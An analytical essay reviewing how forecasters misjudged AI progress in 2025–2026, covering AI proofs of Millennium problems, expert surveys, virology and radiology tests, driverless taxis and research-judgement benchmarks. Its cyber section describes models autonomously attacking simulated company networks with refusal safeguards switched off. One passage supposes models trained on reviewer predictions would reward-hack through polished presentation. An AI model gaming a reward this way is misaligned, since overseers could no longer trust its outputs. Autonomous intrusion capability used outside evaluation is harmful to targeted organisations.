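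OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a good deal of steering by the company's staff. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, staff set agents to work on all the open ones. They told some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to find a blow-up. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September.

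The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on everything they tried. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts Navier–Stokes at about $6.5 million. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results 12 hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work, but the company denies this.

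The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October took far less effort. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The main results of 162 manuscripts had Lean versions, according to Qubit's *„A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts that had no Lean version.

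The best-known result in the release is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which did take more than one prompt to prove. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and its zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these zeros have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that keeps narrowing further up the plane.

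If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^θ, ignoring slowly growing factors. For x = 10²⁴, the October result limits the error to about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. This is stronger than OpenAI's result, since a force of zero is also smooth. Alpöge released the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis the same day.

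He had begun in earnest on 6 October and reached the decisive step on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge built on the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. That method depends on a calculus technique with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it needed √X steps. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand the parts Claude supplied, and he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computation he used.

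The Lean code was 17,374,215 lines long. Code that passes Lean's checks may still prove the wrong theorem or contain a hidden assumption, so checkers confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and that the proof used only Lean's three usual axioms. Several independently written programs then accepted the proof, one in just over three minutes. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof has since shrunk to 300,000 lines or fewer and that mathematicians are starting to understand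 it.

### What forecasters had expected

The most careful survey on the subject is LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The panel includes 339 experts, drawn from highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same monthly questions. Participants give probabilities and explain them in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In one of those surveys, in 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

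| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 182 people | Early 2025 | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps, by 2030 | 20.4% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | The same, by 2040 | 60% |
| Metaculus, 61 people | November 2025 | Next Millennium problem solved | Median September 2031 |
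| Metaculus, 21 people | November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved | Median December 2059 |
| Manifold, 85 people | June 2026 | AI settles the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | 42% |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Another Millennium problem solved by the end of the year | 10% |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved by people with AI | Perhaps 2050 |
| Metaculus | November 2026, just before the proof | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2035 |

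The first row comes from the Metaculus question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, and the two dates of November 2025 also come from Metaculus. CoinRithm, a site that collects market prices, lists the Manifold figure. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the last Metaculus date and adds that the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, because many people on the site don't update their numbers.

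The 58% forecast was one of the oldest and looks the best. Someone who trusted it in early 2025 would have been less surprised by 2026 than someone who followed the later medians. It covered solutions by people or AI, so it isn't directly comparable with LEAP's.

The LEAP experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but a model passed that level on the corrected problems in June 2026.

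Smaller markets required more than a proof. One question on Manifold, which Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* copies, requires publication in a prestigious journal. Early in 2026, traders gave 75% to "no proof", 20% to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to AI alone and under 2% to people alone. They were right to rank a joint proof as the most likely kind, whether or not the 75% was accurate.

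### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers to the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 forecast was about twice the typical panel member's.

He first looked for a base rate. The Millennium prizes had existed for 25 years and one problem had been solved, but Mayland rejected a rate of one every 25 years because the problems are much older than the prizes. He put their average age at about a century. Seven problems open for 100 years make 700 problem-years, with one solution. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the remaining six falls within five years is

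1 − (1 − 1/700)³⁰ = 4%

The historical rate that Mayland rejected gives about 18%, close to LEAP's median of 20%. Some panel members may have used that rate, but the match could also be a coincidence. Most of Mayland's 40% was based on something other than history.

Mayland based little of his forecast on benchmarks. When the interviewer asked whether AI scores in mathematics were a useful guide, he said he didn't know. He thought FrontierMath's hardest tier was closer to a Millennium problem than the olympiad is, but the Millennium problems had demanded intense thought over very long periods. He also reminded himself that tasks people find extremely hard can be easy for machines, and tried not to base his estimate on how hard the problems seemed to him.

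The largest influence on Mayland was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating and decided to take him fairly seriously. He was surprised that the rest of the panel had not, though some may not have seen the remark.

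Hassabis's statement, taken literally, pointed to July 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September. He was right about which problem was within reach and roughly when, but wrong about his own project, since another company produced the proof. People who run laboratories have an interest in optimistic dates, but they also see unpublished results. This case is a reason to give their statements some weight when they name a particular problem and a date.

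### Right about the rules, wrong about the mathematics

Mayland based the 2% forecast for 2027 almost entirely on the Clay Institute's rules. Alpöge's proof meets the plain wording of LEAP's question, but Mayland took "solved" to mean accepted by the institute. The institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after its publication in a suitable outlet, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to be accepted by the end of 2027. The institute accepted the proof of the Poincaré conjecture seven years after publication.

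If LEAP's organisers read the question as Mayland did, the 2027 question will resolve as "no". The Brier score on a yes-or-no question is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better, and Mayland's 2% will score 0.02² = 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the events of 2026 but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 90% will score 0.81, worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50%.

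Mayland found the rule "super satisfying" for this reason, and he was right to use it. But a table of scores would then rank him far above the person who understood how mathematics was changing. Most readers of the survey want to know whether AI would solve a problem by 2027, and his 2% contains almost no information about that.

The same difficulty affects the forecasts for 2030, where it is harder to see. For the institute to accept a solution by the end of 2030, someone has to publish it in a suitable outlet by the end of 2028. The forecast is therefore a product:

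P(accepted by 2030) = P(published by 2028) × P(accepted in time, if published)

A person who gives 40% to the first factor and 50% to the second arrives at 20%, as does a person who gives 80% and 25%. They disagree widely about AI, and LEAP's median of 20% could reflect either view. Mayland suggested that the fine print might explain why the other answers were so low.

Acceptance by 2030 is still uncertain. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof exists as code, and Alpöge has not yet written a version that people can read. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. If the Riemann proof took as long to be accepted as the Poincaré proof did, acceptance would come around 2033, and everyone who gave LEAP a low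 probability for 2030 would look well calibrated.

The superforecasters' 10% forecast for another Millennium problem in 2026 was too low. It was mostly a judgement about mathematics, since they would have answered almost zero if they had been applying the two-year rule.

### Who expected it

On 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3, Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The stakes were even, and Schwartz won $200 about six weeks before the deadline.

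Betting against an event at even odds is attractive to anyone who thinks it less than 50% likely. If Litt put the chance of a proof at 5%, he expected to gain $180 on average, so his loss is weak evidence of poor judgement. Zvi points out that Litt could easily have hedged. If a market had priced a proof at 10%, spending about $22 there would have covered the loss, and Litt would have kept $178 if no proof came. For Schwartz, the bet was worthwhile only if he thought a proof more than 50% likely, which was an extraordinary view in 2024. We can't tell from one win at even odds whether he had good reasons for it.

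On 20 July 2026, someone who posts under the name Myk wrote a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on 21 November, after a string of other mathematical triumphs. The Lean organisations certified the actual proof on that date. But in the story, Gödel's theorems are overturned the following February. Those theorems are proved, so the story is better read as satire and the matching date as a coincidence.

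In December 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky had instead asked people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, since he was sure the news would come. This prepared his readers for the shock, but he gave no date, so it did not help them decide whether to expect the proof in 2026 or 2036.

Tao's record is the most instructive because he made two forecasts within six weeks and one was accurate. When Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results on the Euler equations in September, he wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes, and that success would not surprise him given enough computing power and help from AI. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* quotes the remark. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was public within hours of the Euler announcement.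 In mid-October Tao judged that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and mentioned 2050, but the proof arrived 35 days later.

Tao could judge how far an existing method would go on Navier–Stokes, but he had no such method for the Riemann hypothesis. In March, Understanding AI recalls, he said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's proof may turn out to contain one of these, but James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the argument is conceptually new. If much of it is, Tao correctly described what the problem required but misjudged whether AI could supply it.

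### Whether the earlier results should have moved forecasts further

Metaculus forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis moved from 2059 in November 2025 to the 2040s in July 2026 and 2035 in November 2026. These figures may come from more than one question, but the expected date clearly moved earlier, though even the 2035 forecast was nine years too late.

There were good reasons for caution. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University pointed out in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that the Navier–Stokes agents had followed a programme that people had developed over years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford saw no sign yet of the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. AI had also failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis. When asked to do so, Claude instead produced a partial result on the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August. OpenAI tried every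 open Millennium problem in September and solved one, and its October release solved none of the others.

Those failures were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had moved its agents off the other problems within days, once the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising. The results in the October release had each used little computation. As far as outsiders knew, nobody had yet made a sustained attempt on the Riemann hypothesis with an expert directing the newest models.

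The October release also gave a rough idea of the odds. It contained solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems, or 18%, according to an independent count cited in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The Riemann hypothesis was harder than most of the list, but companies were also willing to spend far more on it. The release also included the zeta result, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see proved in his lifetime.

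A cruder calculation also gives more than 10%. AI had solved one Millennium problem in the first nine months of 2026. If solutions keep arriving independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one more in the last three months is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. One event is a poor basis for a rate. Almost all of the year's results came after May, which would push the estimate up. Overall, the evidence available in mid-October justified forecasting a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis well before 2035, but not confidence that it would come in 2026.

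Alpöge had his proof by 16 November but waited until the day after Anthropic's stock market debut to release it. For those four days, forecasters on Metaculus were estimating the date of something that had already happened, without knowing it. Claude made a similar mistake when a user asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later said its biggest error was not considering why someone would suddenly ask.

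The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave forecasters better evidence about AI than most of the year's other results did. When a company tries thousands of problems and publishes the successes, those may simply be the problems that suit AI. Yudkowsky commented that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, for decades, as the result to watch for. Nobody could therefore have picked it afterwards for being easy.

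### The swing on P versus NP

Within a week of the Riemann proof, traders had also raised the odds for another Millennium problem, P versus NP. The price on real-money markets of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved efficiently. Filling in a huge Sudoku grid, for example, looks much harder than checking a completed one, but an efficient method may exist.

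Zvi calls this an overreaction, although he thinks the old price was too low. A limit from probability theory shows what the traders would have had to believe:

new probability ≤ old probability of the event ÷ old probability of the news

Suppose a trader had given a 5% chance to P versus NP being solved before 2028 and a 10% chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November. The Riemann proof can then raise the P versus NP estimate to at most 50%, and only if the trader had assumed that P versus NP would not be solved before 2028 unless Riemann was proved first. For a trader who had given the Riemann proof 30%, the maximum is 17%. A jump from 5% to over 50% on this news alone makes sense only for traders who had given the Riemann proof less than a 10% chance. Traders who had already raised their Riemann estimates after the summer's results had less reason to change their P versus NP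 estimates.

The prices were also inconsistent with each other. The market price implied a 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of the year, 37 days away. If that rate continued, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, far above the price for that date. Traders may have suspected that a laboratory already had a proof, as one had for Riemann, and there were many rumours. Zvi thinks 16% is too high, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low to be consistent with the rest.

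Cryptocurrency owners also worried, because digital signatures depend on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A team that maintains software for the currency Zcash urged users to leave one of its older systems, citing the Riemann proof and unconfirmed rumours about factoring large numbers. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) reports that analysts at the brokerage K33 were less worried. The Riemann proof does not provide a way to break a signature, and P versus NP was still open on 27 November. Even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method for breaking signatures, or the method might take too long to run.

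## Expert level in other fields: forecasts too late and too early

Biologists misjudged AI in their own field about as badly as mathematicians did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected it to take until after 2030 for an AI system to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about failed laboratory experiments. In April 2025, within months of their answers, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so.

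The standard was demanding because the model had to match the best of five teams. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a LessWrong post, models outperformed 94% of individual expert virologists, even though each expert answered only questions from their own area. The forecasts would therefore have looked even later against an easier comparison group.

The participants' forecasts were probably wrong partly because SecureBio had released the test only that April, so there were no published scores to extrapolate. The experts knew how long people take to learn troubleshooting, and that much of it comes from practice in the lab. That is a reasonable guide to how hard the skill is for a person, but a poor one for a model that has read a large share of what biologists have written.

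The mistake affected a second forecast. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. These numbers are consistent only if the expert thought a match unlikely. For example, someone who gives a match a 10% chance and puts the overall risk at 0.3% must put the risk without a match at about 0.17%. Now that models have matched the team, the experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5%, five times their baseline. But because the match came so early, an expert might instead decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than it seemed.

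OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, another set of questions about laboratory procedures, while experts scored 54%. Whether AI had reached expert level at troubleshooting therefore depended on the test.

A written test also can't show how much a model helps someone working in a laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial by an organisation called Active Site, which studied novices doing molecular biology in a real laboratory. Active Site published the results in February 2026. About half of the 153 participants could use language models, and the others could use the internet but not language models. Only nine people completed the whole series of tasks, four with models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%).

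The trial had too few successes to detect a modest benefit. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain that too. The models dated from mid-2025, so they were about as capable as the one that had matched the virologists. Any help they gave was far from enough to turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

### Simulated company networks

Forecasts about computer security were also too low, as the 2025 survey showed with Cybench. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by giving them a goal on a simulated company network and having them plan and carry out the entire attack without help.

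AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the designers deliberately left a way in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. Results on this network and two others since then are:

| Model | Network | Runs completed |
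|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have had no warning before April. The number of steps completed was more informative. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that evaluation, never finished The Last Ones but completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

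AISI also measures a time horizon for security tasks, much as METR does for software, but it requires 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well.

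It is unclear how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, because the tasks were too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. The model completed all six on every attempt, despite the token limit. AISI could say that it was ahead of the trend, but not whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster pace.

Zero Energy was supposed to stay difficult for longer. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it stronger protection and left no deliberate way in. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity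 test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

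Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability under the test conditions. If the true success rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated protections were running, but no security staff were watching the network. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer openings but also less to search.

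A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. In effect, they began as an intruder who already had a foothold. AISI had made its prediction for a network without this flaw, so the mistake may explain part of the forecast's error. The next version will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

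It probably doesn't account for all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. That model came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its repeated failures didn't show how far it was from success. AISI also saw new behavior from both Astra models in these tests. They treated the network as a research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools.

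It is hard to say whether this was a jump in skill, because AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. The Last Ones allows a rough comparison. Suppose that success falls with task length as on METR's curve, and that the horizon had kept doubling every 4.7 months after April. A model in November would then complete The Last Ones about half the time if the trend started from the first version of Mythos Preview, and about three times in four if it started from the newer version. Instead, two models completed a harder network every time. METR's curve may not fit a single network, but the result looks well ahead of even the faster trend.

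Mathur, drawing on AISI's account, reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a real attacker would also have to get past the safeguards, gain access to the network and avoid or outrun its defenders, which the test left out. The National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief nevertheless thinks the newest models could, and probably can, break into some British organisations unaided. According to Diario TI, he expects models that anyone can download to gain the same ability during 2027. If they do, safeguards would offer much less protection, because people can remove them from models they run themselves.

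### Radiology: reading scans and doing the job

The best-known forecast that proved too early was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has since won a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training them. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

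Ten years have passed. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

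His prediction about images came true early in a narrow sense. In 2017 researchers at Stanford published a system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 the American regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Most look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan. Mousa reports that their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points in a hospital that didn't supply the training data.

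AI systems did better than radiologists on some tests almost as soon as Hinton made his forecast, but they were still well behind on a broader test nine years later. Radiology's Last Exam, published in September 2025, is a set of 50 difficult cases to be diagnosed from images of many kinds. GPT-5 got 30% right, trainee radiologists 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro got just over half right. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are better evidence about Hinton's forecast than about what AI can do with a scan now.

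Reading scans is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which it took 36% of radiologists' time. They spent the rest on tasks like supervising examinations, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. If AI did all of the reading and nothing else, radiologists would have 64% of their old workload, and each could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64). If cheaper and faster readings then led doctors to order 56% more scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

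In practice, AI is far from doing all of the reading. A hospital has to buy the product, a regulator has to approve it, and someone has to be liable for a missed tumour. Insurers may refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Test scores don't measure these conditions, but Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists depended on them as much as on the software's accuracy.

### Driverless taxis

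Driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips is a convenient measure of the gap between their ability and their use. Two predictions about their use missed by a wide margin. In September 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year.

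In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, the figure the LEAP survey used as its starting point. Waymo, the largest operator, was then providing roughly 150,000 paid rides a week. In February 2026 it said it had passed 400,000. If the market stayed the same size and the other operators remained small, the driverless share was about 0.7% by then.

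The cars themselves could drive well by then. Waymo's safety data for its first 127 million miles without a driver, up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people would have had on the same roads. The company collects these figures itself and chooses where it operates, but an effect that large is hard to explain by selection. On the roads Waymo serves, its cars had matched and probably surpassed an ordinary driver, but they made fewer than one in a hundred trips nationwide.

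Zimmer and Musk were wrong about the cars' ability as well as their use. A car that drives impressively in a demonstration may still be far from safe enough to run without a driver. If it makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in a thousand, its success rate is 99.9%, but a service with 400,000 rides a week would have 400 dangerous mistakes a week. METR's usual standard of 50% success would be useless for a taxi, because improving reliability by the last fraction of a percentage point took most of a decade.

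After that, growth depends on factories, depots and permits, city by city. A software company can offer a new language model to all its customers on the same day, but a taxi operator has to build more cars to expand. So use has to be forecast from its own trend. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected driverless cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. Their share was 0.7% early in 2026, so reaching 20% would take 4.8 doublings in a little under five years, or about one a year. That is slower than Waymo's growth in 2025, when its rides more than tripled, but it would have to continue for much longer and with far larger fleets.

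### Judging research proposals

In research judgement, by contrast, models still do badly on the tests themselves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. An answer is correct if it matches the choice of experienced researchers, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while the paper estimates that a human researcher would score 77%.

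When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Anyone extending the trends in mathematics or programming would have expected newer models to close that gap quickly. In the same month, AISI observed GPT-6.2 Astra complete Zero Energy in all twelve attempts.

The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so small differences in score mean little. A score of 60% is about 55 correct choices. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in 25, and when researchers test several models, the best of them will sometimes do that well by luck. The 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. That range separates Fable 5 from the human estimate, if that estimate is accurate, but doesn't establish that the model does better than guessing. The apparent decline from Fable 5 to the newer models may therefore be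 noise.

A score below chance needs the same care. A model would have to make 36 correct choices or fewer (39%) for us to be reasonably confident that it was doing worse than a coin flip. A model that reliably scored that low would be unusual, because its answers would have to contain information about the researchers' preferences, and reversing those answers would give a useful judge.

The labels are also open to doubt. Baig and colleagues first let the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only labels that a researcher had marked with "strong" confidence. Both steps make the benchmark less noisy by raising agreement among people. But discussion can lead people to agree on the wrong answer, and filtering removes the close calls that a good judge most needs to get right. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough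 resources to form a considered opinion.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree with one another. If the proposal they prefer really is the better one in three pairs out of four, a judge who always picked the better proposal would score 75%, slightly below the researchers' 77%. A low score therefore shows that models don't share these researchers' taste, but not necessarily that they have poor judgement.

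*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six language models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The models cited as wide a range of work as the researchers did and took up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

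A model might propose a better idea that everyone else had missed, so matching human papers is an imperfect test of whether its ideas are good. To check this, the study had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so those ideas were mostly weak rather than missed opportunities. Expected success is still an expert's opinion, but this evidence is much broader than 92 pairs and agrees with the result for Fable 5.

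The most likely reason for the slow progress is that laboratories have no checkable reward to train on. A research idea may need months of experiments before anyone can judge it, and the result also depends on how well people carry out the idea. Training a model to predict reviewers' preferences and using its predictions as the reward would be quicker, but it would encourage reward hacking through polished presentation, already models' strongest point.

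## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Since 2016, AI systems have usually reached milestones on tests sooner than forecasters predicted, while practical uses have often come later than predicted. The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made.

| Case | Date and horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Hinton) | 2016, 5 to 10 years | AI reads scans better, so stop training radiologists | Record number of training places in 2025 | Too fast | Reading scans is about a third of the job |
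| Driverless taxis (Zimmer) | 2016, 5 years | Most Lyft rides | Under 1% of American ride-hailing trips in early 2026 | Too fast | Reliability, then building fleets |
| MATH (Hypermind) | August 2021, 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low | Mathematical text, written steps, voting |
| MATH (Steinhardt) | July 2022, 11 months | 73% | 69.6% | 3 points too high | Had recent scores |
| Olympiad gold (XPT superforecasters) | 2022, 3 years | 2.3% chance | Gold in July 2025 | Too low | New training method, no earlier scores |
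| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (AI Digest) | Winter 2024–25, 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point | Opposite errors cancelled out |
| Cybench (AI Digest) | Winter 2024–25, 1 year | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Outdated starting score, trend ignored |
| AI companies' revenue (AI Digest) | Winter 2024–25, 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half | Growth underestimated, outdated starting figure |
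| Public concern about technology (AI Digest) | Winter 2024–25, 1 year | 2% | 0.6% | Too high | Probably a careless round number |
| Virology test (biosecurity experts) | Shortly before April 2025 | After 2030 | April 2025 | Over 5 years late | No published scores |
| Millennium problem (LEAP experts) | Summer 2025, 5 years | 20% chance | Two solved by November 2026 | Too low | Better models aimed at named problems |
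| Riemann hypothesis (Metaculus) | November 2025, open-ended | 2059 | November 2026 | 33 years late | Sustained attempt directed by an expert |
| Time horizon at 50% success (Manifold) | Late 2025, about 9 months | 9 hours | About 16 hours | Too low | Faster pace since 2024 |
| Zero Energy network (AISI) | 2026, to the end of the year | No 2026 model solves it | Two did | Too slow | Stronger models, a setup mistake |

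Nine of these fourteen forecasts were too slow, three were too fast and two were close. Eight of the slow ones were about a test or a named problem, while the three fast ones were about what people and institutions would do. The ninth slow forecast was about revenue, which grew much faster than predicted even though it depends on customers.

### Steady skill behind pass marks

One explanation for the sudden gains is that models' skill grows steadily and the jumps come from how the tests score it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued this about arithmetic, and several later cases fit. A single trend line fits METR's time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 fairly well. MATH scores lie close to one S-curve, with Minerva about six months ahead of it. On AISI's smaller network, the number of steps completed was an early sign of the first full success.

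Misreading an S-curve can also make steady progress surprising. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts. In 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was already about 40% at the end of 2025. He had not fully appreciated that on an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the odds of a right answer, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter.

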